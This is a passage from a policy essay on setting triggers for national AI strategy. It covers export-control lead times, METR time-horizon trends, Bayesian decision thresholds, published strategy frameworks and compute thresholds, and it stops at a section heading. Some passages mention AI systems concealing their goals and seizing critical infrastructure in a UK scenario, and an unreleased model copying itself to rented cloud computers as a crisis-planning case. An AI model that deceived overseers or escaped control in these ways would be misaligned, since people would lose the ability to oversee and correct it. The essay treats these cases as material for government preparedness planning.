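A state would also face ambiguous test results. Anthropic could run any test on its own models and still could not tell whether they had crossed the weapons threshold. A government watching a foreign rival would know much less. It could require domestic companies to show inspectors the kind of evidence that METR saw but could not publish. It could also copy the most successful part of Anthropic's record, which was to act once it could no longer rule out the danger. That rule suits safeguards that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, but not a halt to chip exports.

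A state can turn if-then commitments into regulation, which companies can't rewrite as they can their own policies. Some governments already require developers to publish frameworks. But a government that promises to change its own strategy is in much the same position as Anthropic, since it can revise its own commitments. Writing them into law would make a quiet retreat harder, though still possible, because amending a law usually takes longer than revising a company document and attracts more opposition.

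A state could avoid much of the commercial pressure by applying the same rule to every developer in its territory, because no company would then lose customers to a less careful domestic competitor. Foreign competitors would remain, and a government that halted its own developers would face the argument Anthropic made in February 2026, that others would take the lead.

A government whose trigger depends on a rival's model also cannot keep that model out of use until safeguards are ready, as a developer can with its own model.

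## Where should a trigger be set?

A late trigger leaves too little time to change the policy, and an early one may go off when nothing is wrong. Planners can use two calculations to find a value in between. One works backwards from the failure point, using the lead time and how fast the signpost moves. The other compares the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a miss, and gives the probability of danger at which a government should act.

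### Working back from the failure point

In the earlier example, a government sells AI chips to a rival and wants to stop before its own lead falls below six months. That lead shrank by half a month every month, so officials could find the trigger by addition. Measures of AI capability have tended to double at regular intervals, so setting a trigger for them requires a different calculation.

Suppose the government also wants its sales to have ended by the time AI models can complete a month-long software project, because the rival could then use the chips to run thousands of automated researchers. It sets this second failure point at 160 hours of work, or four 40-hour weeks. If the measure doubles every *D* months and a halt to sales takes *L* months to take effect, the measure will double *L*/*D* times before the halt begins. The government therefore has to halve the failure point that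 many times:

trigger = failure point × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

If the lead time is 12 months and the measure doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period, so the trigger is 160 hours halved three times, or 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger is about 49 hours. A government that waited for 80 hours, half the failure point, would have only one doubling left, which is four months at the faster rate. Either trigger may still look far too cautious on the day a model reaches it.

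### METR's time horizon as a signpost

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's research threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended.

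METR tests each model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Here *h* is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A trigger based on this measure has to state the success rate. According to METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March, but its 80% horizon was about one hour. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a trigger that requires 80% success will go off about a year later than one that requires 50% success at the same number of hours.

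The doubling time depends on the years counted. In January, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems, found a doubling time of 4.8 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measure with much longer tasks. Its main results, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), were a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

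The table shows where each estimate puts the trigger for a failure point of 160 hours.

| Estimate of the doubling time | Trigger if the halt takes 3 months | Trigger if the halt takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 116 hours | 44 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 99 hours | 23 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 78 hours | 9 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 90 hours | 16 hours |
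| 4.8 months (WeirdML) | 104 hours | 28 hours |

On the newest estimate, a government that needs 12 months to carry out a halt should have started when the best models reached 16 hours. They are now at about 40 hours, so it is nearly five months late. If the trend continues, the models will reach the failure point of 160 hours after two more doublings, in a little over seven months, and any halt that takes longer than that will come too late.

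### How far can officials trust the reading?

An error in the measured horizon shifts the estimated date of the failure point. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the failure point is one doubling closer, or 3.6 months at the latest rate. METR considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its older test, and found that it often made the measured horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The test had about 230 tasks, and none took a human more than 30 hours.

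The uncertainty was much larger near the top of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A government with a trigger at 16 or 20 hours could not have told whether the model had crossed it. The estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks. On WeirdML, the same model's estimate was 38 hours, with an interval entirely above 20.

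By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The 16-hour trigger was therefore at the edge of what the test could measure, and the failure point was ten times beyond it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, extends the trend to a working month of 167 hours but excludes models above 16 hours when it fits the line. The new tasks raise that limit, but most of their human completion times are estimates. Estimates were already common in the older test, where METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

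The growth rate of time horizons is easier to establish than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A planner can avoid part of this problem by defining both the trigger and the failure point as multiples of one named model's score, so that an error that inflates every score by the same factor cancels out. Someone would still have to judge what eight times that model's score means in practice.

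A long horizon on METR's original tasks may mean less than it seems to, because those tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs are messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. The exact ratios are uncertain because the horizons were projected, not measured directly, but OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. If the government fears automated research, a trigger based only on checkable tasks could go off well before that danger arrives.

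### How long does a change of policy take?

Lead time includes any delay in measuring the signpost. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, may publish the result much later, and doesn't test every release. A summer 2026 copy of its list had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR publishes results only for public models, so a company's internal models may be further ahead.

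The legal step can be quick, as it was for the remote-access rule. The United States published its first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, and most were in force within two weeks. But this step comes at the end of a longer process. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, a chip designed to stay just within the new limits, and the US government did not publish rules covering it until October 2023. The remote-access rule took similarly long to arrive. About 12 months is therefore a fair estimate for closing a known gap in export controls, and three months would be fast.

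New legislation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, more than 51 months later. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a law that slow would need a trigger set at about one hour to be ready when the horizon reaches 160 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger would have to be set at about half a minute. The AI Act covers far more than a chip ban would, but its timeline shows why a government can't plan to pass a major law after a trigger goes off.

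### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The lead-time formula gives the latest moment to act if the danger is real, but officials will usually be unsure whether it is. In the chip example, a halt would cost the country sales and might needlessly push the rival to build its own chips, while continuing to sell could help the rival overtake the country.

Let *C*_false be the cost of a false alarm, *C*_miss the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the feared condition is present. Both costs are relative to making the right decision. Halting sales has an expected error cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, because it is a mistake only if the condition is absent. Continuing has an expected error cost of *p* × *C*_miss. The government should halt sales when the second is larger, which happens when

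*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + 5), or one in six. At that probability, the government should stop selling even though the alarm will probably turn out to be false. It needs to be more than 50% sure only if a false alarm does more harm than a miss.

### What an alarm says about the probability

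Even when a good indicator goes off, the danger it warns of may still be unlikely. Suppose an indicator goes off in 80% of cases in which the rival is about to overtake the country, and in 10% of cases in which it is not. The probability that the rival is about to overtake, given an alarm, also depends on the prior, the probability officials would have given before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the indicator's two rates, and counting 1,000 imaginary cases is the easiest way to see how.

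| | Prior of 10% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the danger is real | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms (80% of those) | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms (10% of the rest) | 90 | 99 |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 80/170, or 47% | 8/107, or about 7% |

With a threshold of one in six, the government should halt sales in the first case and let them continue in the second, even though the indicator is the same in both. When a danger is rare, there are so many safe cases that even a 10% error rate produces far more false alarms than correct alarms.

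With the same numbers, the indicator is worth having only if the prior is between about 2.4% and 47%, because it can change the decision only in that range. Below it, an alarm won't raise the probability to one in six, so the government should keep selling whatever the indicator shows. Above it, the government should halt sales even without an alarm.

### Using more than one signpost

A second indicator can help in the 1% case. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both will go off in 64% of dangerous cases and only 1% of safe ones. Two alarms then raise the probability of danger from 1% to 39%, well above the threshold.

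This works only because a false alarm from one indicator doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Suppose the second indicator also goes off in half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same tests. The probability after two alarms is then about 11%, and the government should continue to sell. If the second indicator always repeats the first, it adds no information.

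Measures of AI progress often share errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused their training on these fields, partly because a computer can check the answers. The three accelerations may therefore have one cause, and may be weak evidence about progress in work that needs judgement.

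METR's newest tests offer a more independent signpost. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Narrow training would be less likely to set off a trigger that required progress on these tasks as well as on coding. But there are still few such tasks, and people have to score them.

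A rule that requires two alarms also misses more real dangers. In the example, each indicator alone catches 80% of them, but a rule that requires both alarms catches 64%. A rule that requires only one of the two catches 96%, but gives false alarms in 19% of safe cases. Which rule is better depends on how likely the danger was before any alarm and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Officials could also wait for a second reading from the same signpost. This filters out chance errors, such as an unlucky run of tests, but doesn't correct lasting ones, such as a wrong estimate of how long humans take. If readings come every three months, waiting also raises the lead time from 12 months to 15. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger then has to fall from 20 hours to about 12. A first reading at that lower level is more likely to be a false alarm. Planners could reduce the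 delay by testing more often, or by starting cheap preparations after the first reading.

### Policies that can be reversed

A government can act on weaker evidence if it can reverse the action with little harm. Suppose it suspends sales for three months while it investigates, and the suspension does a quarter as much harm as a permanent halt if the alarm is false. If the suspension is just as effective when the danger is real, the threshold falls from one in six to 0.25/(0.25 + 5), or one in 21. The 7% probability in the second case would then justify the suspension.

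By contrast, being able to undo a miss raises the threshold. If the government rents out computing time instead of selling chips, it can cut the rival off later, although it can't take back what the rival has already learned. Suppose this makes a miss only as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold is then one half, so even the 47% case no longer justifies a halt.

These savings are easy to overestimate. A customer that has been cut off once may buy elsewhere, so lifting a suspension might not bring the sales back. Beijing can also limit the trade, as its restrictions on imports of the H200 show.

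### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows the right prior probability that a rival will overtake a country in AI, but planners can work out how high it must be for an alarm to justify action. In this example, the threshold is about 2.4%. Officials with priors of 5% and 30% can therefore agree to act on an alarm, and only those with priors near the threshold need to argue further.

People also disagree about how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be. A chip company will stress lost sales, and a defence ministry the danger of losing the lead. With a prior of 1%, an alarm justifies a halt only if a miss would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. This threshold doesn't settle the dispute, but ministers can decide before the alarm goes off whether they think a miss would be that much worse.

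Sudden jumps are a problem for the lead-time formula. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. Planners can allow for this by dividing the trigger by the largest jump they think likely. If one new model could double the measure, a trigger of 20 hours should be lowered to 10.

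The doubling time may also change after the trigger goes off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR cautions that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. If growth in time horizons also doubled in speed just after a 20-hour trigger, the doubling time would fall from four months to two. Time horizons would then reach 160 hours in six months, while the halt would still take 12.

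Past data can't rule this out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but argues that the same data are compatible with other curves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. For AI systems, tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result is a reason to be cautious about extending it to task lengths that nobody has tested well.

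### Shortening the lead time in advance

A government has more control over its own lead time than over the pace of AI. It can draft the export rule now, obtain any legal powers it needs, and agree with allies on what they will do. It can also issue licences for short periods and have chips delivered in small batches, so fewer are outstanding when a halt begins. Some of this work is useful even if the trigger never goes off, because it helps officials understand the trade better.

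A shorter lead time also makes the trigger less sensitive to the forecast. In the earlier table, if the halt takes 12 months, the trigger ranges from 9 to 44 hours depending on the estimate, a fivefold difference. If it takes three months, the range is 78 to 116 hours, and officials who disagree about the doubling time could accept a trigger near 78 hours without moving far from their own estimates.

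With models' time horizon at about 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, a government that needs three months to stop sales would still have about four months before it had to begin. If the true horizon were 80 hours, the government would have less than three weeks.

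## Which signposts have been proposed for national AI strategy?

Most published proposals for national AI strategy name things to watch, but few state the reading at which a policy should change. One of the fullest is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems in the US government. It argues that every confident AI policy depends on hidden assumptions, and that three matter most. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will stay uneven and hit limits for a long period. The second is whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs. The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or plans to imitate it later.

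### Eight possible worlds

Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as possible and consider a national crash programme |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect models, chips and talent, and give allies selective access |
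| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier and build defences against AI-enabled attacks |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences, and spread American systems before China spreads its own |
| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Keep export controls, but push adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Offer partners access and keep the critical parts at home |
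| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI a central aim of foreign policy |
| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default for industry worldwide |

The advice on export controls changes most between World One and World Seven. In World One, the United States would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, because whoever gets ahead may stay ahead. In World Seven, China could quickly reproduce whatever the United States withheld, so controls would bring less benefit and could in extreme cases hurt American efforts to spread American systems.

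China is racing in both worlds, so the difference must come from the other two answers, how powerful AI becomes and how easy it is to copy. Worlds Three and Five help to separate the effects of these two. In World Five, where AI is limited but hard to copy, Sullivan and Feldman still consider export controls valuable. In World Three, where AI becomes superintelligent but is easy to copy, the value of controls depends on how China is catching up. Controls on American chips are essentially useless if China has developed its own, but they can still delay Chinese companies that rely on theft or distillation. For export controls, ease of copying therefore seems to matter more than how powerful AI becomes, and officials would need to know how a rival caught up as well as how fast.

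Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each of eight possible worlds. The National Security Council would test policies against all eight, and intelligence agencies would track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment. Officials would start with the world they think most likely, then recommend changes when another begins to look more likely. Sullivan and Feldman give no values for the three signals and no deadline for reviewing them.

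It would be a mistake to switch strategy whenever a different world becomes the most likely, because the most likely world can still be improbable. Suppose officials put the chance of superintelligence at 40%, the chance that catching up is hard at 60% and the chance that China is racing at 60%, and treat the three as independent. World Five is then the most likely, at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If an impressive new model leads them to raise the chance of superintelligence to 51%, World One becomes the most likely, at about 18%. The advice would change from keeping controls to tightening them to the limit, even though officials would still think there was about an 82% chance that they were not in World One.

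Sullivan and Feldman partly account for the fact that false alarms and misses do different amounts of harm, because they want policymakers to guard against the most dangerous worlds even if those are unlikely. They don't say how much to spend on that protection, or how unlikely a world has to be before officials can ignore it.

The three questions are also linked. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence. They add that American export controls can make catching up harder. Slower copying might therefore be a result of the controls, and a government that relaxed them in response could remove what was slowing it.

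### Camps, strategies and scenarios

Six months earlier, Webster (2025) proposed a simpler framework in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorting people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect human-level AI very soon, marathoners expect AI to spread gradually through one industry after another, and sceptics compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble.

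If the sprinters are right, Webster thinks the United States should hoard advanced chips, restrict China's access to them and put AI ahead of every other long-term security investment, perhaps cancelling a new fighter or attack submarine. If the marathoners are right, it should focus on using existing models widely and recruiting partners such as India. If the sceptics are right, it should spend less on AI and more on ships and missiles.

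Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now, with adjustments "as conditions warrant", but does not specify the conditions. In August 2025 he thought human-level AI was unlikely in the near term. Sprinters can cite the doubling of METR's time horizon every few months since then, and marathoners can cite the models' poor results on work that needs judgement. If Webster had specified a condition in 2025, such as a particular time horizon on a particular set of tasks, readers could now check whether it was time to switch to the sprinters' approach.

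He criticises the sceptics for having few hedges apart from monitoring, because people are slow to notice advances in AI. To show how fast AI is advancing, he notes that the cost of running a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. His own plan has the same weakness, since it depends on someone noticing in time that the marathon has become a sprint, though he does suggest some early preparation, such as groundwork for a government-scale data centre.

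At RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies and several "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking in almost any future. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As ran a summary by ChatGPT that lists the strategies as follows:

- keep the lead in AI technology
- spread AI quickly through the domestic economy
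- become the hub of the world's AI networks
- make AI safe at home
- share the benefits among Americans
- share them with the rest of the world

These strategies differ mainly in their aims, and signposts can't settle disagreements about aims. Time horizon measurements might show that a lead in AI is shrinking, but not whether Americans should care more about that lead or about jobs. Signposts are more useful once a government has chosen its aim, because officials can then define what would count as failure.

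The British government has taken a third approach in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for departments to test their policies against. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off, where AI systems conceal their goals and gain control over critical infrastructure.

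The UK Government Office for Science assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, and it argues that more data and calculated probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. Sullivan and Feldman, by contrast, want officials to keep updating the probability of each possible world. A government that accepted the Office's view could still use triggers if it tied them to observations instead of to the probability of a scenario.

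The scenarios also suggest some signposts. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same low score for capability, but in Open Frontier the gap between open and closed models almost disappears and misuse is hard to contain. A department could tell these two scenarios apart by watching that gap. Measures of capability might distinguish the other scenarios only late in the decade. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, while AI reaches its most disruptive level from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so rapid progress in 2027 could fit any of the four.

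Scenarios also go out of date. The office wrote its first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, and had to replace it in June 2026. The METR time horizon in the new edition was out of date by November. The office tried to limit this problem by describing what AI can do relative to people in 2030, instead of tracking individual models.

### Calls for a list of triggers

Some proposals leave the triggers for other people to write. In September 2024, during an argument over a Californian AI safety bill, 17 scholars called for a "blueprint" matching conditions in society, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policies (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*). They hoped that people who disagreed about how likely a danger was could still agree on what to do if it appeared. They proposed a series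 of meetings and four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of policies, and finally the blueprint.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises these milestones as "unworkably vague" because it is unclear what would count as achieving them. On a generous reading, researchers had already achieved some of them. For instance, the AI Risk Repository database had classified the risks before the scholars issued their call.

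An article in the newsletter Transformer was more sympathetic. It compared the blueprint to AI companies' if-then commitments and argued that anyone sincerely committed to evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers, because otherwise the demand for more evidence might be a way to avoid regulation. That suspicion may be unfair to Bommasani and colleagues, who also asked for early warning systems, more openness from developers and research on defences. But they wanted a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching law, and without an agreed threshold, opponents can always say the evidence falls short.

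The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes more specific signposts. It summarises a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and other experts at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants thought that ordinary AI benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic danger, so the Federation suggests signposts based on what systems can do, such as automating research and development, working independently for long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions.

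The Federation also suggests that a government-wide centre, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, could be responsible for these signposts. It would bring together intelligence, planning and policy analysis. Words such as "long" and "meaningful" still need definitions. A system that works alone for 12 hours and one that works alone for a month might both meet the description, but would justify very different policies.

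In RAND crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face an emergency that is also a signpost on the way to an AI-transformed future. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion of what the event means and how to respond. Such exercises can reveal, before a real trigger occurs, that nobody has the authority or equipment to carry out a planned response.

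### Preparing without a trigger

Mengesha and colleagues start by planning the response to a crisis instead of forecasting it. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out today who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers they would need to shut it down. Repeating the exercise for many crises shows which abilities a government would need most often.

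The method, called capability-based planning, has three parts. Planners first assemble a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intentional, and looked for scenarios to fit the eight combinations. Working through the combinations stops planners from filling the library with whatever worries them at the moment. American emergency planners had that problem in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

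The second part is a rating of what the government can do. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, a rater answers three questions:

1. Would the capability meet a need in this crisis?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?

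The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.

In the third part, the government applies a rule for choosing among the capabilities. A cautious government might choose those that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects. Another might count only those that change the course of a crisis. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when only decisive capabilities counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

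These results are more illustrations than findings. A complete assessment would rate 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios, for 1,820 pairings, but Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves rather than using a panel of experts. They also assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings don't measure what any particular country can do. They treat the ranking as tentative and acknowledge that a different team would have chosen different scenarios.

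The method leaves out triggers on purpose, which the paper calls "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit". It identifies what a government should have ready, but not when to pay for the parts it might never need. In the pilot, all but one of the 13 capabilities would need preparation before the crisis, and some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of them at once, with no substitutes. If these findings held up in a full assessment, a government that waited for a trigger before starting work would be too late.

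In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly advise the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes, over winning or slowing a race. Resilient AI infrastructure would be useful in most of the eight worlds.

But this kind of preparation can't settle the choice between denial and diffusion. The power to shut down a runaway model is valuable whether or not a government sells chips to its rival, so having it doesn't help the government decide whether to sell. Mengesha and colleagues also want governments to revisit the scenario library whenever conditions cross signposts agreed in advance. Their approach reduces the number of decisions that depend on triggers, but somebody still has to choose a few triggers.

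### Four candidate signposts

The most useful proposed signposts are the three signals that Sullivan and Feldman would track, plus the automation of AI research, which the Federation of American Scientists proposed. In the table, a rival's investment is measured by computing power. By one estimate in Foreign Affairs, American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%.

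| Signpost | Current reading | Who can observe it | How late it arrives | Policy it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress | Software tasks of about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues, relayed by Faisal) | Outside testers for public models, developers for internal ones | Weeks after release, longer for internal models | When to tighten chip controls |
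| Speed of copying | China leads in open-weight models (Government Office for Science), which gives no lag in months | Anyone who can test both countries' models | Only when the rival's matching model appears | Denial or diffusion |
| A rival's investment | About 10% of world AI computing power (Foreign Affairs) | Intelligence agencies, chip suppliers | Before a large model is trained, unless the rival hides the site | How much public money to spend on racing |
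| Automation of AI research | Progress at Anthropic perhaps twice as fast (Newsroom America) | The developer and any assessors it admits | Possibly four months in Anthropic's case | Security and oversight of developers |

Naam argues that the gap between forecasts of frontier progress and companies' own experience is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that pattern holds, the gap between a trigger based on software tests and one based on real work would widen every month, and correcting the first by a fixed factor would not help. A government would therefore have to decide which kind of work its policy is about.

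Speed of copying can be measured only once a rival has matched the model. A three-month delay is known after three months, but a three-year delay takes three years to confirm, and until then officials know only that the delay is longer than the time that has passed. Evidence that denial is failing can therefore arrive much sooner than evidence that it is working well, so a government that keeps controls in place while it waits needs to accept that good news will be slow to arrive.

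The figure for Chinese companies' computing power doesn't show their intentions, since a share of 10% could mean either that China has chosen not to race or that American export controls have prevented it from racing. Webster wrote in 2025 that China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States and that many of China's were reportedly unused, but he also cited a warning that Beijing might be pursuing human-level AI in secret.

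Chinese companies also build models for different reasons. According to The Cipher Brief, Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract customers to its cloud business, while DeepSeek released its own models openly to attract researchers. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. An analyst who counted every new Chinese model as a step in a national race would misread some of these decisions. The share of China's computing power that goes into training its largest models would be a better signpost than total investment, but much harder for outsiders to measure.

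Of the four signposts, automated research may matter most for choosing between the eight worlds, because a high level of it would point towards superintelligence. It is also the hardest for a government to check, and officials have no figure for a Chinese developer comparable to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Measurements of domestic developers could justify stronger security at home, but they would be weak evidence of how close a rival was.

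### A number, an owner and a prepared action

Sullivan and Feldman make the intelligence agencies responsible for the signposts and provide a plan for each possible world, but they set no numerical threshold for starting a plan. The Federation of American Scientists suggests capabilities to track and a body that could be responsible for them, but sets no thresholds. Webster sketches a policy for each camp without giving a numerical threshold or naming a responsible body. Mengesha and colleagues concentrate on prepared actions and note that no British body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities government departments need.

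Filling in the missing parts of one signpost is not difficult, although agreeing on them would be. Suppose Washington committed to reviewing its chip controls if Chinese companies matched two leading American models in a row, each within four months, and had trained both of their own models on Chinese chips. A named testing body would have 30 days to confirm the result. The president would then have 60 days to relax the controls, using a rule officials had already drafted, or publish the reasons for keeping them. If the companies had relied on distillation instead, the prepared response would be to tighten limits on access to American models.

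The numbers in this example are invented. People who want to sell chips would probably prefer a limit longer than four months, because rivals would meet it more often, while people who favour controls would prefer a shorter one. The testing body could compare the models' scores, but it would need intelligence reports to learn which chips had trained them. The Commerce Department would be an awkward owner, because it issues the export licences that the result might call into question.

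## What triggers have governments already written into AI policy?

Governments have written triggers into AI policy since 2023, but nearly all of these triggers put duties on companies. A developer that trains a large enough model, or whose model causes enough harm, must run tests, publish a plan or report to an official. Very few rules oblige a government to act when AI reaches a particular level. Instead, governments mostly have to write reports or review documents by a fixed date.

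### Triggers based on computing power

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips will reach the threshold in about a month.

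Compute is a convenient signpost because developers plan how much they will use. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU AI Act's compute threshold or learning that they will cross it. They then have to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply by default, unless the developer persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also extend them to a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

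But compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the danger it poses. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer could match a 2023 model that took 10^25 operations with about 4 × 10^23 operations in 2026, far below the threshold. To address this, the Act provides that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the technology. Few AI rules oblige a public authority to respond to technical change. But the Commission judges when an amendment is necessary, so critics would find it hard to prove that it had neglected this duty.

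The United States briefly had a higher threshold. *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025 (CGTN, 2026). The trigger had lasted less than 15 months, and it seems no released model had crossed it.

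The United States also uses compute thresholds in its policy of denial. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes Treasury rules that restrict American investment in Chinese technology. The rules ban some investments in AI systems trained with more than a specified amount of compute and require investors to report others. A Chinese developer that trains a larger model can therefore change what Americans may fund without any new decision by the US government. This is the closest current policy comes to an automatic trigger tied to a rival's progress, but it binds investors and does not require the government to reconsider its strategy.

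### State laws in the United States

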